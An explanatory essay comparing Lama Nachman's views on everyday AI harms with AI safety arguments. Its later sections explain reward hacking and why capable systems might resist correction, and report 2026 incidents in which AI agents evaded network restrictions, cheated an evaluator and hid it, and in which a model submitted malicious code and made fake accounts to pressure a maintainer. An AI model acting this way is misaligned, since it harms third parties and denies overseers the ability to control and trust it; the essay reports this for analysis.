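Detecting a gesture is also allowed, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The ban therefore doesn't cover the hand-raising detector that troubled Nachman, even though a school could misuse it in much the same way.

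The ban applies even to people who agree to the monitoring. This goes further than Nachman's view that people should decide what happens to their data, and it suits a classroom or an office better, since refusing might count against a student or an employee. A California bill, AB 1883, would similarly stop employers from using AI to infer emotions (Rosanes, 2026, *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*).

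### Bias and unequal access

A system trained mostly on one group of people may work badly for everyone else. Nachman warned on Pondering AI that trying to fix this by collecting data from the people it missed can create "even more of a problem". She didn't explain why, but one reason may be that it could involve sensing intimate details of marginalized people's lives, which she has expressed concern about.

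Aslan and Durham list bias related to neurodiversity among the risks of Kid Space, since an autistic child who avoids eye contact may be paying close attention. To correct this error, researchers would have to record many more autistic children and have strangers label their facial expressions. The children would lose privacy immediately, but any benefit would depend on whether the system ever worked. Careful consent and local processing would reduce the harm. But a team should first ask whether it needs to detect emotions at all, because if it doesn't, it won't need these recordings.

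Nachman also worries about unequal access. She said that a system that works well but that only some people can afford does the opposite of what she set out to do. Kid Space uses off-the-shelf parts, but a school still needs a projector, a lidar unit, several cameras and space for them. The children in the final study already had a range of devices at home.

Equal access to AI wouldn't guarantee equal benefit. As part of an argument about equity, Nachman observed that experts can spot AI errors that mislead novices. The same chatbot explaining a legal contract might save a lawyer an hour but leave a tenant confidently wrong about the rent.

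### Voice cloning and deepfakes

ALS gradually paralyzes people and can take away their speech. Nachman said that people with ALS and their families had often told her they would give anything to have their own voice back. Software can now imitate a voice from recordings, but the same ability lets a criminal imitate someone's daughter on the phone or a political operative fake a candidate's voice. Berman reminded the 2024 audience of a robocall in New Hampshire that used a deepfake of President Biden's voice.

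Nachman asked on Pondering AI whether developers should refuse to build a capability that has many good uses and some very worrying ones. She said there was no single solution and suggested a mixture of technical safeguards, licensing and policy.

A license can require a company to clone a voice only with the speaker's consent, but it doesn't bind people who get similar software elsewhere. Policy can apply more widely. On 2 December 2026, the EU banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the same day, a grace period ended for generative AI systems already on the market before August, and their providers must now add machine-readable marks identifying output as AI-generated. These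 rules still allow voice cloning for people with ALS, but they won't stop a fraudster from running a model at home that doesn't mark its output.

In 2024, Nachman called for heavy investment in deepfake detection, partly because she feared people would stop trusting anything they see. Intel's detector, FakeCatcher, looks for the slight color changes that blood flow causes in a face on video, so it can't help with a cloned voice on the phone. Wang, who shared the stage with her, called detection a very difficult technical problem and said research on it was underfunded.

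Nachman most wants to help people such as those who speak through a speech aid, and even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag everything they say. A bank that rejected synthetic voices would lock out a customer with ALS who uses such an aid. Her 2022 op-ed also mentioned media authentication, which aims to confirm where a recording came from. That could work better for this customer because it could show that the message came from their own device.

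## Her view of AI risk compared with AI safety

Nachman has many concerns about AI, but they don't usually include an AI system turning on people. In her 2022 op-ed, she wrote that Hollywood loves stories of AI "taking on a mind of its own", and that these can distract from the "more banal" ways poorly designed systems hurt people. Her examples were systems that marginalize people, use data unethically or discriminate.

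AI safety researchers study how to prevent severe harm from capable AI, including systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. This concern is close to the story Nachman calls science fiction, although it doesn't depend on robots or malice.

### Her two kinds of risk

Nachman said more about severe risks at the April 2024 event recorded by Masters of Scale. When Berman asked what to do about deepfakes, she began by dividing AI's dangers into two kinds. Some come from people who are trying to do the right thing, but whose systems are so complex that they are "very hard to control". Others come from people, such as terrorists, who "want to blow up the world" and use AI to help them. She clearly takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, at least when a person intends it.

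Nachman thought the most likely disaster was that people would stop trusting anything they see. "You don't need to have robots blow up the world," she said, because someone could manipulate people into doing it.

People who distrust everything would dismiss genuine footage as well as fake videos, and would probably fall back on whoever they already trusted, which would help a manipulator. Her ranking of the risks is the weaker part of her argument, because she gave no probability for any of these outcomes, and a less likely disaster can still deserve more attention if it would be much worse.

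Nachman didn't explain what she meant by systems that are hard to control, and she doesn't seem to have discussed AI that pursues an aim nobody intended. She came closest on Pondering AI, where she said developers need to make sure a deployed system won't "run amok" without their knowledge. But she was talking about systems that get worse as they learn, and she thought the people working with them could catch and correct the problem.

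The 2024 remarks appear to be her latest public comments on catastrophic risk. They predate the AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, so she may have changed her mind since.

### Hawking's warning

Hawking, the best-known user of her team's technology, was more worried about AI than she was. In December 2014, he told the BBC that AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (World Economic Forum, 2014). The same interview touched on his new communication system, which Nachman's team had built.

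In a question-and-answer session republished by the Future of Life Institute, Hawking later urged researchers to start work on the problem immediately rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". Nachman similarly advises looking for harms before building a system, though Hawking was talking about a far more powerful one.

Nachman has often described working with Hawking, but she doesn't seem to have commented publicly on his warning. Hawking was a physicist rather than an AI researcher, so his argument matters more here than his authority. AI safety researchers have worked out that argument in more detail.

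### How people could lose control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. The argument that it could happen starts with training, in which developers reward a modern AI system for behavior that scores well rather than writing its aims into it line by line. The system may learn to get a high score in a way they didn't want, which researchers call reward hacking.

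Nachman's speech aid has a mild form of this problem, since it can learn to offer convenient replies rather than what the user means. Her remedy is to let the user correct it later, which could work because the aid has no way to avoid correction.

A more capable system might be able to resist correction, and if it has an aim and can plan, it would have a reason to. Shutting it down or retraining it would get in the way of that aim, whatever the aim is. It would also have a reason to behave well while people are watching. The system doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone for this to happen.

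A person overseeing an AI system can correct only the problems they notice. Nachman wants a system to request help when its confidence is low, but a system with the wrong aim may have high confidence in its next step and so not request help. It may also work too fast for anyone to follow. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to guide, similarly says that because agents act with more autonomy, people have less chance to step in before a failure causes harm.

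Testing a system before release may not solve this either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had more commonly begun to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior after release. According to a summary by the security association ASIS International, the report treats loss of control as a hypothesis, but one with high stakes, because regaining control could be expensive or impossible.

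### Two incidents in 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps, according to a summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN-established Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

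Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said the incident combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about. The agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that the people responsible had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

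Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel blamed the wrong party and that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". They say harmful shortcuts are the logical route when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and barely enforces its norms. They would rather hold the company liable than look for a technical fix, and they warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of what it intends.

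They are right that a company is responsible for what its agents do. But their explanation is very close to the AI safety argument, since a system that takes harmful shortcuts to a fixed goal is a standard example of misalignment. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent this, but they would still have to work out how.

The second incident took place in July, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted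 malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, then standard in its cyber tests but no longer, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

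This matters for Nachman's approach because a supervisor could have asked the model about the risk, received the right answer, and been no safer. Requiring a supervisor to approve every contact with the outside world would have stopped the attack. The incident therefore supports keeping a human in the loop, but with the authority to do more than answer when the system asks for help. The drawback is that companies use agents largely so that nobody has to approve each step.

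### Do extinction stories distract from everyday harms?

Nachman's complaint about distraction is common. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and those in the second were split between Americans and Britons. Each participant saw five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. All participants then rated what AI could cause and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

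Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants still thought more likely than existential ones. The only sign of distraction was in the second study, where the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but this narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third study found no such effect.

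This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or job losses. But survey participants can rate every risk highly, whereas foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time, so the experiments can't show whether talk of extinction has moved funding or policy away from present harms. They also didn't test AI developers, whom Nachman may have had in mind, since she goes on in her op-ed to discuss what "we as developers" should prevent. Hoes was suitably modest in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

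Institutions' decisions are a better place to look for distraction. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable AI. They said it would complement work on the broader issues, including the UN panel's. The panel then made loss of control the subject of its first thematic brief. These two documents show how attention could shift without any change in public opinion, though they don't establish a trend.

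Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction from AI have not produced sustained public mobilization, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. That supports Nachman's choice of topics, but it also suggests that talk of extinction distracts the public less than she fears.

### The case for putting present harms first

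Nachman makes the distraction argument in one sentence of her op-ed. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how AI and automated systems affect people, has developed it much further. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but they reject how some advocates weigh those risks.

Their main target is longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. An invented example shows the calculation they object to. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives on average:

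8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

Loi and colleagues see false precision in the calculation that reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves about 10 million people, if 10 trillion future people are counted as well. A law against discrimination could hardly compete with that figure, but nobody can measure so small a change in risk, and the number of future people is a guess. They add that rights and dignity don't belong in such a calculation, because a benefit elsewhere can't simply cancel out a violation of someone's rights.

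They also offer evidence about money and influence, which the survey experiments could not provide. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship program placed a fellow with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. These facts show that people worried about catastrophe have had influence, but not that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms.

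The paper argues that human rights violations could themselves lead to catastrophe. They might erode democracy, and the weakened society might then fail to cooperate against a serious threat. Nachman's fear of mass distrust is similar because in both cases the disaster comes through people and institutions rather than from a machine acting alone.

The argument is stronger against longtermism than against AI safety research in general. Someone can want tighter control of AI agents without giving any weight to future generations, since the people Mythos 5 targeted are alive now.

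### Where the two views differ and agree

| Question | Nachman's emphasis | AI safety emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| What fails? | The design, the data or the way people use a system | The aim a system learns, and the controls on it |
| Who gets hurt? | Users, overlooked groups and a public that can't tell what is real | Anyone an agent can affect, and possibly everyone |
| What evidence counts? | Fieldwork, trials with users and known harms | Adversarial tests, incidents and reasoning about future systems |
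| What does oversight require? | People who can notice and correct errors | Controls that still work if a system tries to evade them |
| When should developers deploy? | When AI improves on what people do without it | When they have good evidence that severe harm is unlikely |

The difference over evidence follows from the kinds of harm each side studies. Nachman's researchers can ask parents what worries them about a classroom system, but AI safety researchers study disasters that haven't happened and so have no victims to interview. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

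The most practical disagreement is over deployment. Nachman told Pondering AI that she would judge a system by results such as errors and productivity. This is a sensible test for the chip-factory assistant, because a technician can correct its mistakes and it can learn from them. But an average can hide rare, severe failures. An agent might outperform every employee on most of its tasks but attack a stranger's software during the rest. Learning from mistakes during use also works only if people can undo the mistakes.

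Still, the two views have a lot in common. Nachman and AI safety researchers both expect AI to make mistakes, want developers to look for harm before release, and think people should be able to intervene. Human oversight is one of Intel's principles. Their remedies overlap too. Qinghua Lu, who works on both AI safety and responsible AI and is a member of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, wants to adapt the incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards used in fields such as aviation and medicine. In the panel's press release, she says these should cover "both the AI itself and the system around it". Nachman makes a similar point when she treats a person and an AI as one unit. Incident reports would be as useful for a classroom system that misreads autistic children as for an agent that escapes its test environment.
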